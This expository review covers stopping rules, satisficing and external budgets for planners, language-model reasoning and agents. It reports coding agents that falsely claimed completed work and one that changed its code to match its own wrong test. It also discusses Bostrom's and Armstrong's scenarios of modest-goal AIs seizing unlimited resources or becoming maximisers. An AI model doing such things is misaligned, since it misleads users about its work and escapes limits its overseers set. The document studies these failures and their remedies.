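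In *Learning When to Quit*, Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021) trained stopping rules on 4,500 recorded path-planning runs. They scored each run as wq − (1 − w)t, where q is the quality of the path, t is the share of the maximum time used, and w is the weight the user puts on quality. Quality runs from 0 for the first path found to 1 for the shortest possible path. Because the shortest path is unknown during a run, they trained a neural network to estimate its length from a map.

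The learned rules were compared with two simple ones. One always stopped after a fixed time, and the other stopped when the path reached a fixed quality. These fixed values were the average time and quality at which the training runs should ideally have stopped. The table gives average scores for one planner, using the learned rule that took into account the whole history of a run.

| Weight on quality | Fixed time | Fixed quality | Learned rule | Perfect foresight |
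|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| 0.6 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.442 |
| 0.4 | 0.176 | 0.010 | 0.191 | 0.244 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | −0.283 | 0.074 | 0.096 |

The fixed-quality rule is a standard of good enough. It did well when quality mattered most but very badly when time mattered most, probably because it could not stop a run that had stalled below the standard. The fixed-time rule never did that badly, and when quality was given the lowest weight, it did almost as well as the learned rule.

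The learned rules depended on knowing how good the current path was. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) drops this requirement for planning under uncertainty, where often only a rough estimate of a plan's quality is available. Its rule learns to infer quality from signs such as the number of trial runs so far, the depth of the search and the difficulty of the problem.

### When a deadline replaces the cost of time

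In these examples, each extra minute makes the result a little less valuable. But with a hard deadline, an answer that arrives a second late may be worth nothing.

Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, solved the case of a single task by working backwards in the same way. Suppose a job has two parts left and earns 10 points if both are done by the deadline. Each minute of work loses 2 points and has a 50% chance of finishing a part. With three minutes left, continuing is worth 0.25 points on average, so the agent should continue. If it finishes nothing in the next minute, it should abandon the job. It would still have a one-in-four chance of success, but trying would lose 0.5 points on average. An onlooker might think the agent had judged the job impossible.

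The problem gets harder when the agent has several possible plans. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) considers two plans that both expire in six minutes. If each needs about five more minutes of planning, an agent that divides its time equally will finish neither in time, so it should work on only one.

Cases like this don't suit the usual value of computation, which weighs each computation's benefit separately against the time or other resources it uses. Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024), in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, studied robots that must plan and carry out a sequence of movements before a deadline. Planning the first movement is useful only if there will be time to plan the rest and perform them all. Their method therefore maximises the chance of finishing on time, instead of adding up the value of separate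 computations.

A robot can also start moving before its plan is complete. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) found that when time is very short, this works better than finishing the plan first. The risk is that the first action turns out to be wrong and can't be undone.

Language models face the same problem when they work with equipment that needs an answer by a deadline. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned 1, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned nothing. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample. With a 60-second deadline, letting the model think before answering raised the average payoff by 0.123. With a 2.1-second deadline, the gain was only 0.005.

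To find out why, they recorded one set of answers and applied different deadlines to it afterwards. With a 2.1-second deadline, 45% of the answers given when the model was allowed to think were on time. These improved on automatic rejection by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.25 for the late answers. The model hadn't used its chance to think in nearly all the on-time cases, and the deadline mostly discarded answers where it had.

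Late answers were worth more than on-time ones, which a profile that records average quality and average punctuality separately would not show. Multiplying the average value of all the answers, 0.16, by the 45% that were on time predicts a benefit of 0.073, but the actual benefit was 0.023. Comparing only similar cases reduced the prediction to 0.047, still twice the actual benefit. A repeat on 300 new cases confirmed that late answers were worth more, but did not confirm that thinking did worse overall than answering directly. Harder cases may take longer, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra value came from the thinking.

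Barazandeh and colleagues also tried asking a language model for a quick answer and a considered one at the same time, and using the considered one only if it arrived by the deadline. Somewhat like an anytime algorithm, this method usually has an answer ready when time runs out. On average it beat the better of the two modes by 0.008, at 1.78 times the cost of requesting only the considered answer.

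Sometimes the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so the downside of thinking longer depends on the situation. *When to Plan* (2026) measures both planning and acting in units of time. Reacting takes one unit for one action. Planning k actions ahead takes k units for the actions, plus planning time proportional to k.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network, which they call a gate, to choose how long a game-playing program should plan. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a fast reflex policy keeps playing while the program plans. The gate scored 45.6 in Tetris, where the best fixed planning time scored 27.6, and it beat the best fixed time by about 10% in the other two games. In Pac-Man, it chose short plans when a ghost was close and long ones when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted quickly on a nearly empty board and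 planned more on a crowded one. An agent that thinks for one frame at some moments and four at others may therefore be following a single stopping rule.

### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

One objection to this is that working out whether more thinking is worthwhile also takes time. The agent might then have to work out first whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end.

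*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) shows that the objection has force. It proves that finding the best balance between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. But the construction in the proof may require running the planner to the end to see what each further step of thinking would have produced, and by then it is too late to save any thinking by stopping early. The extra calculation also takes enough time that the agent would need to budget for it, which starts the regress.

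Deciding how to divide computing time can be hard even with perfect forecasts of what it will achieve. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a newspaper company that plans delivery rounds in three cities overnight and knows exactly how much any amount of computing time on each city would save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build a good schedule an hour at a time.

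Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is hard because some algorithms run for a while before they improve anything. It would be easy if every hour brought less improvement than the one before. Deciding when to stop a single algorithm with a known profile is also fairly easy, because the number of calculations in Hansen and Zilberstein's method grows only in proportion to the number of time steps and the square of the number of quality levels. The difficulty is therefore less of a concern for someone setting a stopping rule for one process than for someone dividing a budget among many.

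One reply to the regress is to use an estimate that takes so little computation that the effort hardly matters. Lin and colleagues had their agent assume that it would think for at most one more step, and repeat the estimate at every move. They tested it on a grid with strong winds, where following the agent's initial rule of thumb incurred about ten times the total penalty of the best route. The method beat every simple alternative, including the best fixed amount of planning, at every penalty they tried for thinking and acting. It did poorly in a version where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. Looking several steps ahead made the results worse, because each forecast built on the errors of the one before. This limits the lesson of the share-price example, since looking further ahead helps only if the forecasts are good enough.

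Another reply is to do the hard calculation before the run. Hansen and Zilberstein's agent looks up each decision in a finished table. Muppidi and colleagues' gate needs one pass through a small network, which takes a tiny fraction of the time of the search it controls. The designer still has to work out the rule, but only once, and the agent can use it many times. However, the rule relies on new tasks resembling the ones used to build it.

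Russell's idea of bounded optimality, also from 1991, answers the objection in principle. The designer looks for the program that makes the best use of a given machine's limited computing resources, without requiring every decision within a run to be the best one possible. Time the program spends deciding how long to think counts against its results. The program doesn't have to justify each stop with a further calculation, so the regress never begins. The designer still has to find a good program, and can rarely prove that it is the best.

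A simple satisficing rule can be the right choice by this measure. For one of the planners that Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez tested, a fixed standard scored 0.588 when quality mattered most, and the best learned rule scored 0.593. The difference was within the margin of error, and the fixed standard didn't require a forecast of what more planning would achieve.

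## Setting a standard of good enough inside the agent

Before an agent can stop at good enough, someone has to choose the standard, and the agent has to be able to tell when it has met that standard. The standard may also need to change during the work, because one that suits one set of options can be too high for another.

### Simon's adjustment rule

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of research on the idea since 1955, reduce the way Simon's house seller adjusts the price to three steps:

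1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it.
3. If none does within a fixed period, change the level by a fixed amount and return to step 2.

In a version by the economist Reinhard Selten, the level rises whenever an option meets it and falls whenever one doesn't.

Suppose an agent chooses a photograph for each article in a magazine and scores every candidate from 0 to 100. Its level starts at 80. After every three photographs that fall short, it lowers the level by 10. If the first photograph it sees for an article is good enough, it raises the level by 5 for the next article.

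| Article | Starting level | Scores in the order seen | Outcome | Level for the next article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 62, 71, 58 | level falls to 70, agent takes the 71 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 77 | agent takes the 77 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 83 | agent takes the 83 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 69, 81 | agent takes the 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 41, 55, 48, 52, 39, 57, 63 | level falls to 70, then to 60, agent takes the 63 | 60 |

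For the first article, the agent went back to a photograph it had passed over, because its 71 became acceptable when the level fell. An onlooker could think that the agent had no standard and had compared three photographs and taken the best.

The number of misses an agent allows before lowering its level can partly stand in for a search cost, since an agent that is short of time should lower its level sooner. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car sales in which nearly all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The intervals were shorter in areas with more people and more rival dealers. A car that nobody buys in a busy market is probably overpriced, so the dealer learns this sooner.

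### When a simple standard beats a calculated one

An adjustable level does worse than a calculated one if the calculation uses the right odds. Three searchers illustrate the size of the gap in the earlier example, where each look subtracts 0.02 and a searcher can return to earlier options. The first keeps the level ideal for values between 0 and 1, the second keeps the level ideal for values between 0 and 0.7, and the third starts at 0.8 and lowers the level by 0.1 after every two looks that fall short.

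| Rule | Average net value, options from 0 to 1 | Average net value, options from 0 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 0.8 | 0.8 | never stops |
| Fixed level of 0.53 | 0.724 | 0.533 |
| Start at 0.8, lower by 0.1 after every two misses | 0.758 | 0.507 |

The adjustable level is never the best of the three, but it loses no more than 0.042 in either case, and the searcher can use it without knowing which case applies. The fixed level of 0.53 is also safe in both, but to choose it, the searcher has to know how poor the options could be.

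Artinger and colleagues make the same distinction for satisficing in general. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the searcher knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities and can do the calculation, but a simple standard can do better when the searcher doesn't know them or the calculation is too large for any computer.

Even when the odds are known, the best rule is often to stop at the first option that meets a standard. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37%, then hire the next candidate who is better than all of them. The disagreement is therefore about where the standard should come from.

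The evidence for simple rules comes mostly from prediction. Marketing managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a certain number of days won't return. Across 60 datasets, this rule predicted purchases and similar events better than sophisticated machine-learning methods that used more information. Another simple rule judges two options by the first feature that distinguishes them. On 20 datasets, it was less accurate than multiple regression on past data but more accurate on new data. A complex model has more quantities to estimate, so it can fit chance patterns in past data that don't recur in new data.

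These comparisons support the use of thresholds, but they don't test a search that stops at the first acceptable option. The studies of car dealers and taxi drivers come closer. Most taxi drivers' hours fit a simple rule, such as going home after earning a fixed amount. Hourly earnings turned out to be barely predictable, which weakens economists' objection that such a driver goes home too early on good days. The objection matters only if the driver can tell that the next hour will be a good one. The studies show that people use such rules and that the rules suit their circumstances, but not that they earn more than the best calculation would.

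An agent that has performed the same kind of task thousands of times can estimate the odds from past runs, and a level calculated from them should do better than an adjustable one. On an unfamiliar task, an adjustable level is safer.

### What the agent measures

A standard is useful only if the agent can measure its results against it. Current agents do this in several ways.

| Measure | The agent stops when | Main weakness |
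|---|---|---|
| Tests | its work passes them | the tests may miss faults |
| A verifier's score | another program or model gives a high enough score | work can score well without being good |
| Self-assessment | it judges that its evidence or work suffices | the judge may share the worker's mistakes |
| Confidence in a provisional answer | the answer is probable enough, or stays the same | a model can be confident too early |
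| Internal activity | a classifier detects that the model is ready to answer | the classifier may fail on another model or task |

A standard can also have several parts. In an eye-tracking experiment that Artinger and colleagues describe, shoppers choosing instant noodles behaved as if they had a separate acceptable level for each feature. When they found a packet that met every level, they gathered a little more information about it before they stopped searching. A coding agent does something similar when it reruns all its tests after the last repair.

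The researcher agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* answers questions about long records, such as months of conversation. In each round, it searches the records, opens folders or reads files, and then judges whether it has enough evidence to stop. It also has a budget of 20 rounds.

| Test set | Stopped within 5 rounds | Median rounds | 90th percentile | Reached 20 rounds without a positive judgment |
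|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (long conversations) | 95.6% | 3 | 4 | 0% |
| LongMemEval (chat histories) | 82.8% | 3 | 6 | 0.4% |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 84.0% | 3 | 8 | 0% |
| HotpotQA (facts in scattered documents) | 43.8% | 6 | 14 | 4.7% |

The agent searched longer when the evidence was scattered, as one would expect if it has a standard of good enough. It also stopped sooner when folders and summaries made the evidence easier to find, averaging 3.16 rounds on LoCoMo, compared with 3.57 for the same records without them.

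But a positive judgment is weak evidence that the answer is right. On LongMemEval, 65.2% of answers were correct and only 0.4% of questions reached the limit, so about 34% of questions must have ended with a positive judgment and a wrong answer. In some of these cases, the agent may have found the evidence but the separate model that writes the answer misused it.

The agent first learned when to stop by imitating successful runs of a larger model. Later training rewarded it for the share of relevant records it found and did not penalize extra rounds, so the reward did not encourage it to stop early. The 20-round limit is therefore a useful safeguard, even though the agent seldom reaches it. Some other designs also force an answer after several useless searches in a row.

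### Ending a model's reasoning early

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five such models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. Early-exit methods try to cut some of this later reasoning by checking the model at intervals and having it stop and answer when some measure reaches a set level.

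*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example that shows why the level is hard to set. A model had to work out how old Allen will be in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are now in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers recorded what it would have answered at earlier points.

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
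|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109. A rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would stop at 128 tokens with 99, which is Allen's present age. A rule that requires three in a row would get the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens, when stopping would save almost no tokens.

Min and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-30B when consecutive answers agreed cut token use by 91% but lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. Checking whether to stop can also use more tokens than it saves. On one set of science questions, a confidence-based stopping rule made another model generate about four times as many tokens as it did without interruption, because the model kept producing provisional answers.

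The paper's own method, PUMA, waits for a reasoning step that repeats the one before, then prompts the model for a provisional answer. It does this again at the next repetitive step. It ends the reasoning if both answers are the same, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and confidence hasn't fallen by more than 0.03. If the model has written more than 50 steps and keeps repeating itself, PUMA lowers the required confidence to 0.8. Lowering the standard after a long search without success is close to Simon's adjustment rule.

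In Min and colleagues' tests, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average without lowering accuracy. But *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten early-exit methods on five models and found that PUMA lowered accuracy on maths and science questions for all five. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models.

| Method and what it measures | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
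|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning | 0.381 | 0.469 | 0.297 |
| DEER: confidence | 0.773 | 0.686 | 0.715 |
| Answer Convergence: repeated answers | 0.741 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| PUMA: repetitive steps, then confidence and agreement | 0.799 | 0.651 | 0.720 |
| TERMINATOR: internal activity | 0.450 | 0.572 | 0.286 |

No method gave the best balance of accuracy and tokens on every model and task. TERMINATOR, which reads the model's internal activity, doesn't need provisional answers, so its checks take little computation. But on R1-Qwen3-8B it did slightly worse than a model that didn't reason at all.

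Most methods failed most often because they stopped the model before it had a reliable answer. A model can also stop too late, after reasoning its way from a right answer to a wrong one. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues stopped models at random points and sampled eight answers at each. Accuracy usually rose with more reasoning. Where it fell between an earlier point and a later one, the drop exceeded what chance would explain by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Setting the standard too low therefore seems to be a greater danger than setting it too high.

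A model can also continue reasoning in its answer after its reasoning phase is cut short. When the researchers stopped Qwen3.5-4B early, nearly half of its answers contained signs of further reasoning, such as "wait" or "hmm". Counting these words is a crude measure, but it suggests that stopping early reduces the total amount of reasoning by less than it appears to.

### Choosing the level from past errors

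Dong and colleagues set the level based on the errors a user will tolerate. In their terms, a stopping rule "loses" a question if the early answer is wrong and full reasoning would have answered it correctly. If the user accepts losing 5% of questions, the procedure tries many levels on questions with known answers. It keeps those that pass a statistical test for staying within 5%, then uses the one that saves the most reasoning.

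They applied this procedure to a learned stopping rule, which combines features such as confidence and agreement between answers, and to a plain token budget that is the same for every question. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the plain budget saved 20.5%.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On maths problems with two Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the budget. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it saved 4 to 14 points less. Much of the difference came from questions that the model would get wrong however long it reasoned. A budget stops the model at a fixed length, which loses no correct answers on these questions. A rule that waits for signs of a settled answer may let the model reason about them for a long time.

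The robot planner with a fixed quality standard had the same weakness when it stopped improving before it reached that standard. A standard of good enough works well when an agent can meet it, but the agent needs another stopping rule for when it can't.

The chosen level also depends on the task used to test it. When Dong and colleagues applied rules from one set of questions to another, 18 of 44 pairings lost more than 5%. Repeating the procedure on the new questions brought every loss back within the limit. An agent that does well at one kind of work may therefore need a new level when the work changes.

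### When the agent is a lenient judge

A high standard achieves little if the agent wrongly believes its work meets it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) studied this in *Multi-step SWE* by giving nine models 69 long software projects. Each project had 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a program to the next version of a language. The agent had two to four hours for each step and built on its own earlier code. Tests mostly hidden from the agent then determined whether the step passed.

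Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. To find out why agents stopped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the agents' final messages. They withheld which model had written each message and whether the step had passed.

| Final message | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reports completion and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names a failing check, missing feature or other problem | 26% |
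| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

When the researchers repeated the sorting on 209 steps, 94.5% got the same label. But the labels describe only what agents wrote. An agent that reports completion may have believed the task was done, or may have given up without saying so.

An agent's report that it had finished was weak evidence that the work was good. Steps that an agent reported complete without naming a shortcoming still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative than most. Its steps failed 26% of the time after such a report, compared with 43% overall. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

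Agents typically stopped once they had passed the public tests or tests they had written themselves. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but got the size of certain elements wrong. The public tests had only 2 cases of that kind, while the hidden tests had 22. If an agent misreads the specification, the tests it writes will contain the same mistake, and its code will pass them. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two parts of an email command to match its own test, although it had a document that gave the correct order.

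Raising the pass mark wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the code already passed every test the agent was using. The successful runs differed mainly in what they checked the code against. In a project on secure network connections, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run built an independent test program and fixed the faults it found, whereas a failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested its work against only one existing program. A check that doesn't depend on the agent's own reading of the task may therefore improve a stopping rule more than a higher pass mark would.

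The 26% of agents that named a problem and stopped anyway are harder to explain. They had a median of 66 minutes left, so most weren't out of time. They may have had a lower standard than the user, judged that repairs weren't worth the effort, or thought they couldn't fix the problem. Their final messages don't show which.

Zeng and colleagues also compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same step, and found that they lasted almost equally long (median ratio 1.05). Agents don't seem to detect when their work needs more time, and they can also overestimate its quality when asked to score it.

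### A stopping rule is different from a goal

Agents that stop too soon have a standard that is too easy to meet. But an agent with a modest standard can also never stop, if it tries to be as certain as possible that it has met that standard.

Simon's seller uses the function V, which is 1 for an acceptable offer and 0 for any other, as a stopping rule. A seller could instead maximise the expected value of V, which is the probability of getting an acceptable offer. Both approaches can be called satisficing in the literature, but they lead to very different behaviour. Artinger and colleagues trace the second approach to Borch, who in 1968 modelled a decision maker trying to minimise the chance of bankruptcy.

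Suppose an agent has written a report with a 10% chance of containing a serious error. If each check finds and fixes half of the remaining errors, the chance of an error after n checks is 0.1/2ⁿ.

| Checks so far | Chance of an error | Reduction from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 points |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.25 points |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.625 points |
| 4 | 0.625% | 0.313 points |
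| 5 | 0.313% | 0.156 points |
| 6 | 0.156% | 0.078 points |

An agent that submits the report once the chance of an error is at most 1% stops after four checks. If its goal is instead to maximise the probability that the report is free of serious errors, even a fiftieth check is worthwhile, because each check still lowers the chance of an error, though by less than the one before. If checking has no downside for the agent, it never submits the report.

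Ordinary instructions can differ in the same way. An agent told to "check the report twice, then submit it" has a point at which to stop, but an agent told to "make absolutely sure that the report has no errors" has none if it takes the instruction literally.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more extreme version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a very capable AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it makes more. If the goal is exactly a million, it can keep counting and inspecting them instead. Either way, a target that looks modest gives the AI a reason to use unlimited resources.

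One remedy is to let the AI accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, but Bostrom argued that this doesn't guarantee a modest plan. A plan that uses every available resource to raise the probability to 99.9999% also meets the standard, and the AI will adopt it if it is the first acceptable plan it finds. A satisficer's choice therefore depends on both its standard and the order in which it considers its options.

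Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in his 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an agent accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough, and one available plan is to turn itself into a maximiser or build one. That plan meets the standard, because a maximiser would achieve at least as good a result. The agent has no particular reason to choose it, but its standard gives it no reason to refuse either. The standard determines when the agent stops looking for a plan and doesn't limit the plan's effects.

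### Ways to limit the effort

The simplest response is to penalize effort. If the penalty for each check equals that for a 0.1-point rise in the chance of an error, the agent in the example stops after six checks, because the seventh would reduce the chance by only 0.078 points. Even a penalty a thousandth as large would make it stop after 16 checks.

This depends on how quickly the benefit of checking shrinks. If the chance of an error after n checks were 0.1/(n + 1) instead, the agent would make 315 checks at the lower penalty. The penalty must also cover all the effort that matters. An agent penalized only for its own steps can still start another program whose steps carry no penalty, which is close to Armstrong's objection.

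Another reply is to stop the agent from choosing extreme plans. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected result, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If one of 1,000 equally likely plans scores very well but would be a disaster, a maximiser might choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the best 10% would choose it at most 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking an ordinary action at random, or ten times in this case.

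The ordinary actions limit how much effort a quantilizer spends. If people check a report between zero and five times, it may favour plans with four or five checks, but it won't check forever. The protection is only as good as the collection of ordinary actions, and it weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row, because the factor of 1/q can compound with each choice.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based designs, which change the agent's goal so that it tries to hit a target for its expected result instead of exceeding it. Three checks give the report a 98.75% chance of being free of errors, and four give it 99.375%. If the target is 99%, the agent can hit it exactly by making three checks and then a fourth with a probability of 40%. A fifth check would take it further from the target, so it has no reason to continue even if checking uses no resources.

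This removes the incentive to check forever, but it relies on the agent's estimate of its own error rate. The lenient judges in Zeng and colleagues' study would count the target as met and stop. A target for the expected result also doesn't rule out harmful ways of reaching it, so the designs need further criteria for choosing among the plans that reach it.

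## Setting a budget from outside

A budget protects the user from an agent that keeps working towards a standard it can't meet. Whoever sets the budget has to choose its unit and size, decide whether to tell the agent about it, and plan for what happens if it runs out partway through a task.

### Choosing the unit

| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | tasks with a real deadline | a slow or busy machine gets less done in the same time |
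| Tokens | limiting how much a model thinks and writes | hard to set in advance for a task with many steps |
| Tool calls | limiting how much an agent looks up or changes | a call can return one line or a whole book |
| Steps | making sure that a loop ends | one step can involve a little work or a lot |
| Money | limiting the total bill | the amount of work it buys changes with prices |

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) capped the number of tool calls that web-search agents could make, arguing that calls determine how much outside information an agent can reach. They also calculated the cost of each question, pricing a search or page visit at 0.1 cents and tokens at the model provider's rates. One agent with a limit of 100 calls per tool averaged about 16 calls and 9.9 cents per question. The calls accounted for only 1.6 cents of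 that, so a cap on calls limits cost mostly indirectly, by limiting how many tokens the model uses.

*BAGEN* separates the tokens an agent uses from the resources its actions commit. In its warehouse simulation, an agent manages stock over 24 weeks under limits on money, time and storage space. These limits interact because holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse. A token cap would not stop the agent from ordering too much.

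### Choosing the size

A designer can give the agent a generous limit on some trial tasks and measure how much of it the agent uses. But average use can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' results show. For the web questions below, the limit applies to each tool, but the average counts only searches.

| Task and model | Limit on calls | Average calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
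| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 14.0 | 12.4% |
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 46.0 | 36.8% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 50.7 | 53.2% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 53.6 | 63.0% |

The share of runs that reach the limit is a better guide to whether raising it will help than the average number of calls. The search agent reached a limit of 50 on only 0.8% of questions, so doubling the limit changed almost nothing. The coding agent averaged 46 calls under a limit of 50, but raising the limit to 60 increased its success rate by 16 percentage points. An average below the limit can still include many runs that the harness cut off shortly before they would have succeeded.

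The designer can then compare the price of a higher limit with its benefit. Raising the coding limit from 60 to 70 calls increased the average token bill from 20.4 to 21.6 cents per task, and the agent solved about 10 more tasks per hundred. Each additional solved task therefore cost about 12 cents, compared with an average of 38 cents per solved task at the lower limit. A user who values a solved task at more than 12 cents should prefer the higher limit.

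### Telling the agent

An agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan around it. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a small component, Budget Tracker, to the harness. At the start of a run, it gives the agent guidance on how to use its tools when the budget is plentiful or scarce. After each tool response, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain.

| Task and model | Limit on calls | Success without the tracker | Success with the tracker |
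|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a limit of 50, the coding agents used about 46 calls with or without the tracker, so the agents with the tracker made better use of the same number. They may have finished their work before the harness could cut them off. Avoiding the cutoff can't explain the improvement in customer service, where agents with the same limit averaged fewer than 7 calls. The tracker's advice may have encouraged agents to work more thoroughly even when they were far from the limit.

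Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS. It keeps a checklist of what to look up and adjusts it to the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each part of the question, then accepts it, continues with the same approach, or tries a different approach.

On a set of Chinese web questions, plain agents got at most 30.7% right and gained nothing from budgets above 30 calls. They tended to stop because they judged that they had a good enough answer or were stuck, so they left the extra calls unused. BATS got 29.8% right with a budget of 3 calls, passed the plain agents with 5, and reached 37.4% with 200. These figures count only each agent's first attempt.

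Only part of this gain comes from making the agent aware of its budget. The next table shows results on the same questions as the system is built up in stages, with a limit of 100 calls per tool.

| Agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 31.5% |
| With Budget Tracker | 32.9% |
| With planning and checking too, stopping at the first answer that passes | 39.1% |
| Using the remaining budget for further attempts as well | 46.0% |

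The tracker alone added 1.4 points, no more than the variation between repeated runs of the plain agent. Planning, checking and further attempts added much more, but they all used the budget information, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would work without it.

Telling an agent its budget can also lead it to do unnecessary work. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* answered later when the stated budget doubled, so agents can treat a generous limit as a target.

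### Cutting off the last attempt or letting it finish

Suppose an agent has a budget of 4,000 tokens and makes repeated attempts at a maths problem. The first attempt uses 3,000 tokens, and the second would use 2,500. Under a hard cap, the harness interrupts the second attempt after 1,000 tokens, so the user pays for 4,000 tokens and gets one answer. Under an advisory cap, the harness checks the total only between attempts, so the second attempt finishes, and the user gets two answers but pays for 5,500 tokens.

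*Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measured the difference using 19,200 recorded attempts by the model gpt-oss-20b at 120 competition problems. Half of the attempts were labeled "low" reasoning effort and half "high". A simulated controller went through up to 16 attempts per problem and returned the most common answer among the finished attempts. Both rules used the same attempts in the same order.

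| Effort | Cap | Correct, strict | Average tokens, strict | Correct, advisory | Average tokens, advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 37.3% | 4,000 | 50.1% | 7,500 |
| Low | 8,000 | 47.0% | 7,900 | 52.8% | 11,400 |
| Low | 16,000 | 52.8% | 15,400 | 55.5% | 18,700 |
| Low | 32,000 | 57.0% | 25,900 | 57.6% | 28,500 |
| High | 4,000 | 18.5% | 4,000 | 61.6% | 18,700 |
| High | 8,000 | 33.7% | 8,000 | 61.9% | 21,300 |
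| High | 16,000 | 47.2% | 16,000 | 62.4% | 26,400 |
| High | 32,000 | 62.0% | 31,900 | 63.3% | 38,100 |

At small caps, the main benefit of letting an attempt finish was getting any answer at all. With high effort and a cap of 4,000, the strict rule returned no answer in 80.5% of cases, and 86% of its tokens went to attempts it then discarded. The advisory rule returned no answer in 32% of cases. In those cases, the first attempt had hit a separate 32,768-token limit in place when the recordings were made.

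The same nominal budget can therefore mean very different amounts of work. With high effort and a cap of 4,000, the advisory rule used nearly five times as many tokens as the strict one. A strict cap of 32,000 is a more informative comparison. It did about as well as the advisory cap of 4,000 (62.0% against 61.6%) but used 70% more tokens. This still isn't a test with equal resources, because the two rules spread their tokens differently across the problems.

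An advisory cap also doesn't limit the maximum number of tokens an agent can use. With high effort and an advisory cap of 4,000 tokens, at least one case in twenty used 32,768 tokens or more, over eight times the cap. A designer who wants finished answers and a predictable maximum can set a hard limit some way above the advisory cap.

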